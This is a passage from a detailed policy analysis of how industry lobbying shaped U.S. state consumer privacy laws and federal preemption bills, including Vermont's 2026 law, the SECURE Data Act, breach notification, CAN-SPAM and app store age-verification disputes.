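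The bill's supporters had prepared for the lobbying. Monique Priestley, the representative leading the effort, invited legislators from other states to tell a Vermont committee about the pressure they had faced. EPIC's *State Lawmakers Testify about Industry Influence on Privacy Bills in Vermont Hearing* (2024) reports that five testified that April. One was Kentucky senator Whitney Westerfield, who, according to Tech Policy Press (2025), said the industry had taken over his attempt at a privacy law to pass its own bill.

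On the other side, the State Privacy and Security Coalition worked with local business groups, including Vermont's Chamber of Commerce and its ski areas association. Governor Phil Scott vetoed the bill that June, partly because he feared its private right of action would make Vermont the least welcoming state for many companies and nonprofits, according to Recorded Future News. In a message quoted in LexisNexis' *Consumer privacy remains focus for state legislators*, he asked legislators to adopt Connecticut's law instead for "regional consistency". Legislators tried to override the veto and failed.

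Legislators could not agree on another bill in 2025, when Connecticut Public (2025) described a continuing conflict over strict protections and their possible effect on local businesses. They passed one in May 2026, and Scott signed it in June. In *Data Privacy Bill Advances with Significant Changes Following Intense Debate* (2026), the Vermont Chamber welcomed the movement away from House proposals that would have made the state "a significant national outlier". The representative assigned to present the bill to the House voted against it, then lobbied senators to reject it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center and Consumer Reports had also urged a no vote, according to EPIC's *Vermont Governor Signs Data Privacy Bill* (2026).

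The Future of Privacy Forum nevertheless calls the law one of the broadest in the country. As Scott had asked, it closely follows Connecticut's law, but in its 2025 version, with some changes from 2026. It covers companies that handle sensitive data on as few as 3,000 Vermonters and lets people find out which third parties bought their data. A business group that supported the Connecticut model in 2024 for consistency had less reason to object after Connecticut tightened its law.

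The opponents of the 2024 bill did win on enforcement. Only the attorney general can enforce Vermont's law, and until mid-2029 the attorney general may offer a company 60 days to cure a violation. Legislators added a statement that they would consider a private right of action if the attorney general did not get enough money to enforce the law, which commits them to very little. In the same session, though, they let people sue genetic testing companies that mishandle their data, so they were evidently willing to allow private lawsuits in a law that affected fewer businesses.

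### What residents gained

Defenders of the template first argue that it lowers companies' costs. If states use the same definitions, a company can build one system for handling requests from customers across the country. Szabo says that small businesses in particular struggle to afford compliance with many different laws. But Solove (2026) points out in *Understanding the Patchwork of U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws* that most of the laws exempt small businesses. He also finds more similarities than differences among them, so companies already have much of the uniformity they asked for. The cost argument persuaded Love at first, but she changed her mind when she considered how companies already adjust to different rules across the Atlantic.

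Their other argument is that the laws gave people rights they didn't have before. Cullimore told Axios (*Tech's state privacy play*, 2022) that Utah's law was not as strong as some advocates wanted but that having a law was an improvement. But when EPIC and the U.S. PIRG Education Fund graded the 19 state laws then in existence, eight received an F and none an A, according to EPIC's *Oklahoma, Alabama enact weak privacy laws* (2026). Those grades measure the laws against what privacy advocates want, so they don't show how much better off residents are than people in a state with no law.

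Whether residents lost anything depends on what would have passed otherwise, and in some states probably nothing would have. North Dakota's House rejected a strict bill by 75 votes to 19 in 2021, shortly after a hearing at which only companies and industry groups testified. In Oklahoma, lobbyists helped stop a strict bill the same year, and the state had no broad privacy law until it passed one like Virginia's in 2026. A light law in 2021 would have given Oklahomans some rights five years sooner. But the strict bill's failure is poor evidence that legislators would never have accepted it, because lobbying was part of the reason it failed.

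### Later departures and the count in 2026

Some states added to the template. Love started with Delaware's law and changed it, although lobbyists asked her not to. Maryland's 2024 law limits data collection to what a requested product needs and bans the sale of sensitive data. New Jersey's sponsor, Raj Mukherji, rejected the Connecticut text that lobbyists offered him and passed one of the toughest state laws. In 2025 Oregon banned the sale of precise location data and of data about children under 16. Even Virginia moved to ban sales of precise location data in 2026, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Privacy in Bloom* (2026).

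In March 2026, Oklahoma enacted the first new state privacy law in nearly two years (Bloomberg Law, *Recent Lull in State Privacy Laws, Explained*, 2026). Alabama, Louisiana and Vermont followed, bringing the total to 23 states according to *CCIA Report Highlights Expanding State Privacy Regulation* (Jones, 2026), a November press release from a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google. Byte Back (2026) counts 24. The difference seems to be Florida, whose law applies mainly to very large companies and which some lists leave out.

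The association warned of a growing patchwork and called for a national framework. It had some grounds for complaint, because Connecticut, Delaware, Maryland and New Hampshire had all added requirements that year. But new state laws don't necessarily add much to a company's costs. Sourcepoint, which sells privacy software, told customers that Oklahoma's law required nothing substantively new of companies already subject to the other state laws.

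Of the four new laws, only Alabama's doesn't require formal assessments of risky data uses. It also exempts businesses with fewer than 500 employees if they don't sell personal data. Morgan Lewis' *New US State Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026) finds that all four laws leave enforcement entirely to the attorney general and provide for a cure period, which ranges from 30 days in Louisiana and Oklahoma to 60 in Vermont. Louisiana's cure provision expires seven months after the law takes effect. No state's broad privacy law, including California's, lets people sue a company simply for ignoring their request to opt out.

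## How the state privacy laws shaped bills in Congress

Congress has taken up three major privacy bills since 2022 and passed none. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022 and the American Privacy Rights Act of 2024 had sponsors from both parties and were stricter than most state laws. The SECURE Data Act, which House Republicans introduced in April 2026, closely follows the Virginia template and would stop states from passing stricter laws.

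### The bargain of 2022

The American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022 would have given companies one federal law in place of most state privacy laws, and given consumer groups a private right of action. Disagreement on those two points had held up earlier bills, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022). Frank Pallone and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the senior Democrat and Republican on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, sponsored the 2022 bill together.

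The bill's central provision would have let a company collect, use or transfer only the data reasonably necessary and proportionate to provide a service someone had requested, unless it was acting for one of 17 permitted purposes. The company would usually have needed express consent before passing sensitive data to a third party. The bill would also have banned targeted advertising to people a company knew were under 17, prohibited most discriminatory uses of data, and required the largest data holders to assess their algorithms for potential harm.

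The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, would have enforced these duties alongside state attorneys general and state privacy agencies. Starting two years after enactment, injured people could also have sued for damages and legal fees after notifying the FTC or their attorney general. Small and medium-sized businesses would have had a chance to fix the problem first.

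The bill would have overridden state laws "covered by the provisions" of the act, but it preserved 16 categories of state law, including breach notification and general consumer protection. It also exempted several statutes by name, including the Illinois biometric law that had produced many lawsuits.

Forty-eight public interest groups urged Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, to move the bill forward, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) supported it. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, objected that it had "major enforcement holes". California's attorney general and nine other attorneys general objected to its ceiling on state protections. Technology companies had wanted a national standard for years, but Axios' *Pelosi rejects bipartisan privacy bill* (2022) lists their criticism among the obstacles that had kept Congress from passing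 one.

Light state laws had little visible influence on this bill. Only five states had broad privacy laws at the time, and the bill's limit on data collection was much stricter than Virginia's. Maryland later based its own 2024 limit on the bill's wording, according to EPIC's deputy director, Caitriona Fitzgerald, in *Testimony on H.R. 8413, the SECURE Data Act*.

### California's campaign

California's governor, Gavin Newsom (2022), wrote to Pallone the day before the committee voted, stressing that Californians already had robust rights and the country's first data protection agency. That agency told House leaders in August that the bill could nearly eliminate its ability to do its job. Californians for Consumer Privacy, the group behind the state's privacy ballot measures, also lobbied Pelosi. In *H.R. 8152, The American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022), the group called the bill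 a "Trojan horse" that would take away rights that almost 9.4 million Californians had voted for.

Pelosi sided with her state, California, on September 1. She praised the committee's work but said California must be able to keep "offering and enforcing the nation's strongest privacy rights", according to Orrick's *Pelosi cites preemption concerns in federal privacy bill* (2022). The House never voted on the bill. LegiScan's *American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022) shows that the last action on it was its placement on the House calendar on December 30, days before that Congress ended.

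California's law was probably no stronger than the federal bill. Brookings cites a chart by three advocacy groups comparing 25 features of the two. The groups rated the federal bill stronger on 14, California's law stronger on two, and the two roughly equal on the other nine. Two of the three groups had backed the bill, but the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove also thought it was stronger, even though both would have preferred to leave room for state laws.

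California's stronger argument was that its agency could write new rules as technology changed, and that the federal bill would have removed much of that power. Brookings, which favoured the bill, conceded that California's law might adapt better. An essay titled *Nancy Pelosi Is Blocking Landmark Data Privacy Legislation* defended Pelosi partly because the bill would have stopped California from passing stronger laws.

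So a large state with its own privacy law can hold up a federal bill that would override it, even when the federal rules are better for its residents on most points. But California also had an agency whose powers were at stake, a well-funded campaign group and the Speaker of the House, Nancy Pelosi. Even so, the state's opposition may not have been decisive. Brookings expected the bill to pass the House if Pelosi allowed a vote, but Cantwell might still have blocked it in the Senate.

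California's influence also depended on who held office. Pelosi ceased to be Speaker when Republicans took control of the House in January 2023. The next month Newsom, the attorney general and the privacy agency again asked Congress for a federal law that would be a "floor, not a ceiling", according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Attorney General Bonta, Governor Newsom and CPPA File Letter* (2023). By 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, was one of the sponsors of the SECURE Data Act.

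### The second bipartisan bill

In April 2024 Cantwell joined McMorris Rodgers in proposing the American Privacy Rights Act. It too limited the data companies could collect and overrode most state privacy laws, with exceptions. The bill had separate sections on enforcement by the FTC, states and "persons". According to Fitzgerald, the private right of action was a heavily negotiated compromise that let people seek court orders and compensation for actual losses. EPIC supported the bill despite disliking its preemption clause. House Republican leaders objected to it, the committee cancelled a vote that June, and the bill expired when that Congress ended.

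Thirteen states had broad privacy laws by January 2024, most of them built on the same framework as Virginia's. If the spread of that framework had been enough to weaken federal bills, the 2024 bill should already have looked more like Virginia's law.

### How much of Virginia's law is in the SECURE Data Act

Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican and the committee's new chairman, set up a privacy working group in February 2025. ACT | The App Association, a trade group, recommended to it the Kentucky, Texas and Virginia laws as the foundation for "a preemptive federal standard", and praised all three for excluding private lawsuits and giving companies 30 days to fix violations.

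In April 2026, John Joyce, a Pennsylvania Republican, introduced the resulting bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Securing and Establishing Consumer Uniform Rights and Enforcement over Data Act* (2026). Parts of it are nearly identical to the Virginia General Assembly's *Consumer Data Protection Act* (2021). Both texts define precise location as a position accurate to within 1,750 feet and exclude data from "advanced utility metering infrastructure systems". Both give a company 45 days to answer a request, with a possible 45-day extension, and 60 days to decide an appeal.

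The drafters are unlikely to have arrived at the same radius and the same exception for utility meters independently, but they may have copied them from another state that had already copied Virginia. Future of Privacy Forum's *Contextualizing the Proposed SECURE Data Act in the State Privacy Landscape* finds the bill closest to the narrower state laws, such as those of Kentucky, Tennessee and Utah. The table compares the SECURE Data Act with Virginia's original act and the 2022 bill.

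| Provision | 2022 bill | Virginia, 2021 | SECURE Data Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data minimization | What a requested service needs, or one of 17 permitted purposes | What the company's disclosed purposes need | What the company's disclosed purposes need |
| Opt-out rights | Targeted advertising and transfers to third parties | Targeted advertising, sales and some profiling | Targeted advertising, sales and a narrower range of profiling |
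| Private suits | Allowed after two years | None | None |
| Right to cure | Only before some private suits | 30 days, no sunset | 45 days, no sunset |
| Risk assessments | Required for large companies' algorithms | Required for risky uses of data | None |

The data minimization clauses differ by only a few words. Each limits collection to what is "adequate, relevant, and reasonably necessary" for the purposes a company has disclosed. Connecticut's attorney general, who enforces a similar clause, has called it an "exploitable standard" and recommended that his state adopt Maryland's rule instead.

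Like Virginia's law, the bill lets people opt out of three activities, but it defines one of them, profiling, more narrowly. Virginia lets people refuse profiling that contributes to decisions about lending, insurance, education, housing, jobs, health care and basic necessities, among other things. The federal right would apply only when a company denies someone health care, rented housing or a job. The bill also would not require companies to honour a browser's opt-out signal, as 12 states do, but would give the Commerce Department three years to report on whether such a signal is feasible. Fitzgerald points out that browsers and websites already use the technology, and that the 12 states' laws protect 80 million people.

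Like the Code of Virginia's *Enforcement; civil penalty; expenses* (2021), the federal bill leaves enforcement to public officials, in this case the FTC and state attorneys general. Both would have to give a company 45 days to fix a violation before acting. Fitzgerald gives the example of Texas's lawsuit accusing the insurer Allstate of secretly collecting and selling drivers' location data. Under the bill, a company in that position could stop within 45 days and pay nothing for what it had already done.

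A company that followed an approved code of conduct would also be presumed to be obeying the law. EFF sees this as a tacit admission that the bill gives regulators no new resources for enforcement.

The bill is stronger than Virginia's original act in some respects. It would require data brokers to register with the FTC and companies to get a parent's consent before processing the data of anyone aged 13 to 15. Fitzgerald thinks parents would get so many consent requests that they would soon learn to ignore them.

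But Virginia has changed its law since 2021. A 2024 amendment restricts what companies can do with young children's data, as the Code of Virginia's *Data controller responsibilities; transparency* sets out, and in 2026 the state moved to ban sales of precise location data, which the federal bill does not ban. Virginians could therefore lose protections if the federal bill, which is modelled on an earlier version of their law, passes.

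### A much broader ceiling

The SECURE Data Act's preemption clause would override any state law that "relates to the provisions of this Act", and it has no exceptions. The 2022 bill used the phrase "covered by", which courts read more narrowly. The Reason Foundation's *The SECURE Data Act could reduce compliance costs and improve consistency*, which favours the bill, also says it would act as a federal ceiling.

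Future of Privacy Forum thinks the clause could displace Illinois's biometric law, Washington's health data law and the California Delete Act, which lets people send one deletion request to every registered data broker, as well as the broad state privacy laws. Courts would have to decide whether it displaces each law. Some of California's rules might survive because they protect employees' data, which the federal bill exempts. But California's privacy agency could not enforce the federal law, a power the 2022 bill would have given it.

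A clause this broad can also stop states from filling gaps in the federal rules. Suppose a company generates face scans from customers' photographs. The bill's definition of biometric data excludes anything generated from a photograph, so the scans would not trigger its consent requirement for biometric data. Illinois might not be able to require consent either, because a court could find that its law still "relates to" the federal act, leaving the practice unregulated.

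### Whether a weak federal law is better than none

At a House subcommittee hearing on June 3, 2026, Fitzgerald argued that a federal privacy law with weak rules and broad preemption would be worse than none, because it would take rights from people in stricter states and stop every state from responding to new technology. This argument is more credible because EPIC supported the 2022 and 2024 bills, accepting preemption when it thought the federal rules were stronger than most state laws.

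Whether she is right depends partly on where someone lives. Maryland residents would lose a ban on the sale of sensitive data and get a consent rule instead. Fitzgerald counted only 22 states with broad privacy laws, so people in the other 28 would gain rights to see, correct and delete their data. For them, her argument depends on what their state might have done later. Hawaii had no broad privacy law, but its Office of Consumer Protection opposed the bill because it would limit the legislature's power to deal with new technologies, according to Maui Now's *Hawaiʻi OCP opposes federal act* (2026).

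Fitzgerald overstated some of her case. She told the subcommittee that the bill was weaker than the weakest state law, but Future of Privacy Forum notes that it limits data collection, which Iowa's and Utah's laws do not. Later in the same testimony she called it weaker than "nearly every one" of the state laws, which is closer to the truth. She also listed the Fair Credit Reporting Act among federal laws that let states go further, although that act bars states from doing so on several subjects.

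Business groups replied that states had already tried these rules. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Business associations welcome federal data privacy legislation* (2026), they praised the bill for building on "proven" state frameworks developed by both parties and said it would end a confusing patchwork of state laws. Ashli Watts, head of the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce, told the subcommittee that small businesses were struggling with differing state requirements and that "the model is proven", according to IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026). Guthrie added that the United States was competing with China to innovate, not with Europe to regulate.

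The sponsors had a similar answer on private lawsuits, which the bill doesn't allow. Zweifel-Keegan and Botero (2026), in *SECURE Data Act*, report that the drafters were quick to point out that the states' "consensus framework" doesn't allow them either. Joyce and Guthrie told S&P Global that the bill would hold companies accountable through "clear, enforceable protections".

Many states have adopted the framework, which is good evidence that legislators will pass it, but not that it protects people well. Companies also helped create the consensus they now cite. In 2024 Whitney Westerfield, the Kentucky state senator who had proposed a stricter privacy bill, named the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce when he described the pressure to stop it. He said large companies in the State Privacy and Security Coalition had informed the Chamber's position. Two years later the Chamber told Congress that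 the model was proven.

The argument about costs is better. ACT says the state laws "overlap completely at a high level", but that differences in drafting make compliance harder without improving privacy. A single set of definitions would solve that problem, but Congress could adopt one and still require every company to honour the opt-out signal. The trade groups cited light state laws as the basis for a federal rule and asked for a ceiling, so they meet the last two tests of the defensive strategy, though they have not yet obtained the ceiling.

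At the end of August 2026, the bill had 11 sponsors, all Republicans, and was still in committee, according to LegiScan's *SECURE Data Act* (2026). It had not become law by early December, and it will expire if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in January 2027.

### What companies gained without a federal law

Companies got much of what they wanted from the states, without Congress. Marjorie Smith, a New Hampshire legislator, told The Record that the industry wanted as many states as possible to pass "about the same" law because Congress wasn't acting. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union called the result a "de facto national standard". In the states that adopted it, companies face similar duties and almost no private lawsuits under these laws. But they have no protection against states that later go further, as Connecticut and Maryland have done.

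Some privacy advocates suspect that companies promoted state laws to reduce the pressure for a strict federal one. This is hard to prove, because the federal bills of 2022 and 2024 faced other obstacles, including opposition from California and the House Republican leadership.

Future of Privacy Forum finds that state privacy laws influenced the SECURE Data Act far more than earlier federal bills. But the state laws were not the only influence. Republicans wrote the bill without Democrats, and they had wanted similar terms before most of the state laws passed. A draft that committee Republicans released in November 2021 would already have overridden state laws and excluded private lawsuits. By 2026, Republicans could use tested wording from the state laws and present such a bill as a consensus rather than as one party's position.

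The bill would probably become stricter before it passed, because it would need Democratic votes in the Senate. The Future of Privacy Forum suspects that the drafters left out some provisions to have something to concede. But negotiators could add risk assessments and a browser opt-out and still have a weaker bill than the one the same committee approved almost unanimously in 2022.

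## Data breach notices, spam and app store age checks

Companies have also asked Congress to override state technology laws that they did not write or want. They failed with data breach laws but largely succeeded with spam laws. In the newest dispute, over age checks in app stores, Meta supports the state laws, while Apple and Google, which would have to do the checking, oppose them.

### California's breach notification law

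In 2002 California became the first state to require companies to tell people when someone had stolen their data. The California Legislature's *SB 1386* (2002) applied from July 2003 and covered state agencies as well as businesses. They had to notify Californians when an outsider had acquired, or probably acquired, unencrypted data such as a name together with a Social Security number. Customers injured by a violation could sue the business.

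The Investment Company Institute (2002), which represents mutual funds, told the bill's sponsor, Steve Peace, that it strongly objected to the notice requirement. It predicted that the bill would cost Californians millions of dollars a year without preventing identity theft. The requirement became law anyway. In 2004, business groups lobbied against a bill to extend the requirement to paper records, and legislators voted it down, according to InformationWeek's *Law Requires ChoicePoint to Disclose Fraud*.

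California's law became famous in February 2005, when ChoicePoint, a data broker with about 19 billion records, disclosed that criminals had obtained some of them. Regan (2009), in *Federal Security Breach Notifications*, credits the breach with putting the subject on Congress's agenda. The law protected only Californians, but the consumer advocate Mierzwinski (2005) told a Senate committee that attorneys general in other states had forced ChoicePoint to follow the law's notice rules nationwide. TeachPrivacy, a privacy training company, thought that without the law, the FTC might never have reached its later settlement with ChoicePoint.

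Other states then acted quickly. Roll Call's *What's a Data Breach?* (2015) reports that the breach affected 163,000 people and that 22 states passed notification laws the same year. Most of the laws passed after the breach followed California's model, according to Bingisser's *Data Privacy and Breach Reporting* (2008). Alabama and South Dakota were the last two states to pass a notification law, in March 2018. Breach notification therefore had a template too, but businesses had fought the law it came from, and it spread more because of the scandal than because of lobbying.

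### What makes a breach law lighter

The most important choice is the trigger, which determines when a company has to notify people. Suppose a thief steals a laptop that holds the names and unencrypted Social Security numbers of 10,000 customers. Under California's law, the company would generally have to tell them, because an outsider now has their data. Under a law with a risk-of-harm trigger, it would have to do so only if the theft was likely enough to lead to fraud. The company might decide that the thief just wanted a laptop and not notify anyone.

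Data brokers were among those who wanted a narrower trigger. TeachPrivacy reports that they were pressing Congress for a weak notice rule that would override stronger state laws. The bill it criticized, from Florida Republican Cliff Stearns, required notice only if there was "a significant risk of identity theft", generally exempted encrypted data, and gave victims no right to sue. TeachPrivacy objected mainly that the company that had leaked the data would apparently judge the risk itself.

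The encryption exemption is poor evidence of industry influence, because California's law had one from the start. If the stolen laptop had been encrypted, the company would not have had to notify anyone in California either. The exemption also gives companies a good reason to encrypt their data.

Not every bill with a risk trigger favoured companies, either. A Senate bill from Arlen Specter and Patrick Leahy covered encrypted data, required companies to give victims up to a year of credit monitoring, and made it a crime to deliberately conceal a breach. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *Significant Federal and State Legislative Activity* (2005) notes that the bill's exceptions went beyond California's. A company could skip the notices if it consulted law enforcement and concluded that the risk was minimal.

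Legislators, for their part, wanted a threshold because they feared that people who received too many notices would start to ignore them, according to the trade publication eWeek. That worry is reasonable, but it isn't a reason to let the company decide whether a breach meets the threshold.

### Why Congress left the breach laws alone

The Information Policy Institute (2013) argued that any notification standard had to be national. If states set the triggers for notice, it predicted, national companies would follow the strictest state's rule where they could and improvise where they couldn't. The prediction is probably right, but it weakens the complaint about a patchwork of state laws, because a company that already follows the strictest rule gains little from uniformity and much more from a national rule that lets it send fewer notices.

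Consumer groups also wanted a federal law. Consumers Union asked Congress to require notice nationwide, and Senator Dianne Feinstein of California offered a bill modelled on her state's law. But Governing, a magazine about state and local government, reported that the groups worried the finance industry would lobby for a federal law weaker than the state laws. The Stearns and Specter-Leahy bills would both have overridden the state laws.

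Congress then spent years arguing over how much risk a breach had to pose before companies must notify people. Some members wanted the standard to be a "significant" risk and others a "reasonable" one. By late 2008 more than 40 states had passed breach notice laws, but Congress had passed no general law. It passed narrower rules for the Department of Veterans Affairs in 2006 and for health records in 2009.

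In April 2015, after large breaches at retailers, a House committee approved the Data Security and Breach Notification Act by 29 votes to 20. The bill would have replaced state notification laws with a single national duty to notify, which would not have applied if a company found no reasonable risk of identity theft or financial harm. That July, attorneys general from 47 states asked Congress not to preempt their laws. One of them, Maryland's Brian Frosh, called preemption "ill-advised" in Next TV's *State Attorneys General Fight Preemption Of Data Breach Laws*. Retailers and banks also fought over whether banks, which already had federal breach rules, should be exempt. The full House never voted on the bill.

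Blaine Luetkemeyer, a Missouri Republican, and Carolyn Maloney, a New York Democrat, tried again with a draft in February 2018. The draft would have required a company that suspected a breach to investigate it first, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *State AGs Have Bone to Pick with Proposed Federal Breach Notification Law* (2018). The company would then have had to notify people only if it found a reasonable risk that the breach "has resulted in identity theft, fraud, or economic loss", as quoted by SuperTalk Mississippi, a radio network. Read literally, that wording covers only harm that has already happened, but a notice is most useful before then, while people can still freeze their credit.

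Thirty-two attorneys general objected that March. Dissent (2018), in *32 state Attorneys General to Congress*, counts 20 Democrats and 12 Republicans among them. In a passage published by the North Carolina Department of Justice, they called the states "active, agile, and experienced enforcers", and they had cases and staff to support that claim.

The case for a federal ceiling had also weakened by the time the draft appeared, because 48 states already had breach laws. The draft could have given people a new right to notice in only two states, and both passed their own laws within weeks. In the other 48, it would have replaced laws that were often stricter. The SECURE Data Act is easier to defend on this point, because more than half the states have no broad privacy law.

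States kept improving their breach laws in the meantime. California's original law did not specify what a notice had to say. The state later required companies to explain how to contact credit agencies and to report breaches to the attorney general, according to EPIC's *California Passes Updated Data Breach Legislation* (2011). In 2019 legislators considered a 45-day deadline. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2019) noted that Google learned of a breach affecting half a million accounts in March 2018 and disclosed it that October. A federal ceiling passed in 2005 would probably have prevented the 2011 changes.

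### Spam

By 2003 more than 30 states had laws on spam, or unsolicited commercial email. Most banned deceptive messages or made senders honour requests to stop. That September California passed a much stricter opt-in law, which barred companies from emailing advertising to Californians unless the recipient had agreed to it or already did business with the company. Recipients could sue for $1,000 per message, up to $1 million per incident. The law was due to take effect on January 1, 2004.

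The California law never took effect, at least in that form. President George W. Bush signed the federal CAN-SPAM Act on December 16, 2003, and it took effect on January 1, 2004, the day the state law was due to start. Under the federal act, an opt-out law, a company may email anyone until they ask it to stop, as long as the message isn't deceptive and includes a postal address and a way to unsubscribe. The FTC, state attorneys general and internet providers can sue, but ordinary recipients cannot. A shop that sent one honest advertisement to 500 Californians who had never heard of it would have risked $500,000 under the state law and nothing under the federal one.

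The act overrides any state law that "expressly regulates" commercial email, except where the law prohibits falsity or deception. It also leaves in place general state laws, such as those on fraud and trespass. Marketers and large internet companies supported the federal bill. Several attorneys general, including California's, complained that it was full of loopholes, but it passed the Senate 97 to 0 and the House 392 to 5.

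Timing explains much of the difference from breach notification. Senators Conrad Burns and Ron Wyden had been promoting versions of the federal bill since 2000, and a Senate committee approved the latest one in June 2003, three months before California enacted its law. California's law gave the bill's supporters a deadline. Companies faced a strict state law that was weeks away, and Congress could respond by finishing work it had already begun.

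The companies also had a better argument for uniform rules on spam than on breach notices. An email address doesn't show where its owner lives, as Congress noted in the CAN-SPAM Act. A cautious sender might have had to follow California's rule for every address, which would have made it the national rule in effect. But a company that has lost customer records usually knows which state each customer lives in, because it has to write to them.

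California also had not enforced the opt-in rule. Its attorney general had won a $2 million judgment against a spam company in October 2003, but under an older law. No Californian had yet used the new right to sue, so there was no example of a case that the federal act would have prevented. States had more experience suing over deceptive spam, and Congress left state laws against it in place. Washington's attorney general had brought such a case in 1998.

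Because of that exemption, people can still sue over email more than twenty years after companies got rid of the opt-in rule. Washington lets people collect $500 for each email that breaks its law. In 2025 the state's Supreme Court held that the law covers any false or misleading information in a subject line, in a case about Old Navy emails that allegedly misstated when sales would end.

### App stores and the fight between Meta and Apple

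A company's main concern about age checks may be which company has to do them. Insurance Journal's *Meta Clashes With Apple, Google Over Child Age Check Legislation* (2025) reports that at least eight states had passed laws since 2024 requiring social media platforms to verify ages and protect minors. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, argued that app stores should check ages instead, much as a liquor store checks a customer's ID. Apple replied that its app store was more like a mall and Meta was the liquor store.

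Meta lobbied for the app store laws that Utah and Louisiana passed in 2025, and Texas passed a similar one. Legislators in 20 states introduced bills that Meta backed. Apple and Google sent dozens of lobbyists to argue that Meta was avoiding its own responsibilities.

The Texas law requires app stores to verify every user's age and get a parent's consent before anyone under 18 downloads an app or makes an in-app purchase (Cobler and Nguyen, 2026, *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect*). Developers must say which of four age groups their apps suit. As a developer, Meta therefore has some duties too, but Apple and Google do the more costly and sensitive work.

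When a 15-year-old in Texas wants to join Instagram, Apple or Google checks the child's age and asks a parent to approve the download. Under Florida's social media law, Meta itself must get a parent's consent before a child that age can have an account.

It is less clear who wrote the app store laws. Three people familiar with the funding told reporters that Meta was helping to pay for the Digital Childhood Alliance, a coalition of conservative groups that campaigns for these laws. Neither Meta nor the alliance answered directly when asked about the funding, though Meta said it had collaborated with the alliance. Pixel Envy's *Lobbying Firms Funded by Apple and Meta Are Duelling on Age Verification*, a blog post, attributes the model text to the alliance. Even if both reports are right, they don't show that Meta drafted legislation itself, as Amazon did in Virginia. Child safety groups also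 had their own reasons to support the app store laws.

The dispute divided trade groups that had often worked together on privacy. The Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed the app store laws even though Meta is a member, and Meta reportedly failed to make it stop. An Apple-backed group, ACT | The App Association (2026), attacked the federal version as "Meta's" bill and warned that it would force small developers to collect sensitive data about children. ACT had wanted a national privacy rule based on state laws.

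California chose another model in October 2025. Its Digital Age Assurance Act requires operating system providers to collect users' ages and send apps an age signal, as Loeb & Loeb's *Children's Online Privacy in 2026* (2026) explains. Developers must request the signal. Once they have it, the law treats them as knowing the user's age, so they can no longer say they didn't know a user was a child. That knowledge can trigger their duties under children's privacy laws. The act still applies to Apple and Google, which make the main phone operating systems, but it does not require them to ask a parent about each download.

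### The courts and the federal app store bill

The computer association and a student group sued over the Texas law in October 2025. That December, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas (2025) blocked the law shortly before it was due to take effect. Judge Robert Pitman compared the law to making every bookstore check each customer's age at the door.

In *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit let Texas enforce the law from late May 2026 while the case continued. The judges reasoned that an app download is a commercial transaction even when the app is free, because users give up their data in exchange. On that view, Texas needed to show only a reasonable fit between the law and its goal of protecting children. The judges also thought Pitman had probably gone too far by blocking enforcement against everyone,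 not just against the people and companies that had sued.

The Supreme Court declined to block enforcement on July 6, ABC News reported in *Supreme Court won't block state from enforcing age verification law* (2026). These orders decided only whether Texas could enforce the law during the appeal. *US appeals court mulls constitutionality of Texas app store law* (Swift, 2026) reports that when the appeals court heard full argument on August 4, the judges seemed to be considering sending the case back to Pitman.

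Other states have moved more slowly. Alabama passed an app store law that takes effect in January 2027, and Louisiana postponed its own until July 2027. The computer association dropped its challenge to Utah's law after the state delayed most of it until May 2027 and gave up the power to enforce it. Private lawsuits are now the only way to enforce Utah's law, though companies usually try to keep them out of such laws.

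The federal bill would change that. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 3149* (2026) gives app stores duties much like those in Texas and leaves enforcement to the FTC and state attorneys general. It protects a developer from liability under the act if it relies in good faith on a store's age signal and meets certain other conditions. It also bars any state law "related to the provisions of this Act", except contract and tort law.

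A clause that broad would probably override California's rival model and the private lawsuits that Utah allows. It might also override state laws that make social media companies check ages themselves, because the bill tells developers to use the app store's age signal. If courts read it that way, Meta would be freed from those laws as well as gaining uniform rules for app stores.

The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Full Committee Markup Recap* records that the bill passed the committee by only 26 votes to 23 in March 2026. A broader children's bill, the KIDS Act, also at first barred states from passing stricter laws, and it passed the committee on a party-line vote. Its Republican sponsor, Brett Guthrie, then agreed with the Democrat Frank Pallone to allow them, a change Pallone had refused to make to the 2022 privacy bill.

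The House passed the revised KIDS Act by 267 votes to 117 in June, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). The compromise also added privacy protections for minors, so both the floor and those protections may explain the wider support. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who sponsors a stricter bill, said the Senate "cannot and will not accept" the House version, K-12 Dive reported. Neither the KIDS Act nor the app store bill had become law by early December.

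### The three cases compared

The table applies the five tests of the defensive strategy to each case.

| Test | Breach notices | Spam | App store checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies shaped the state text | Not California's original notice duty | Not California's opt-in rule | Meta lobbied for it, but its role in drafting is unclear |
| The text was lighter than the live alternative | No | No | Lighter for Meta, heavier for Apple and Google |
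| Companies carried it to other states | No, states mostly copied California | No | Yes, Meta backed bills in 20 states |
| Companies cited the state laws as a basis for a federal rule | Mainly as a patchwork to replace | Mainly as a patchwork to replace | Yes, Meta cited support in 20 states |
| The federal rule they sought was a ceiling | Yes, but Congress did not pass it | Yes, with an exemption for deception | The bill has one, but Meta's part in the clause is unclear |

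Breach notification and spam meet only the last test. In both cases, companies asked Congress for a federal ceiling on state rules even though they had no lenient state law to offer as a model. A request for preemption is therefore weak evidence that a company's earlier support for state laws was part of a plan.

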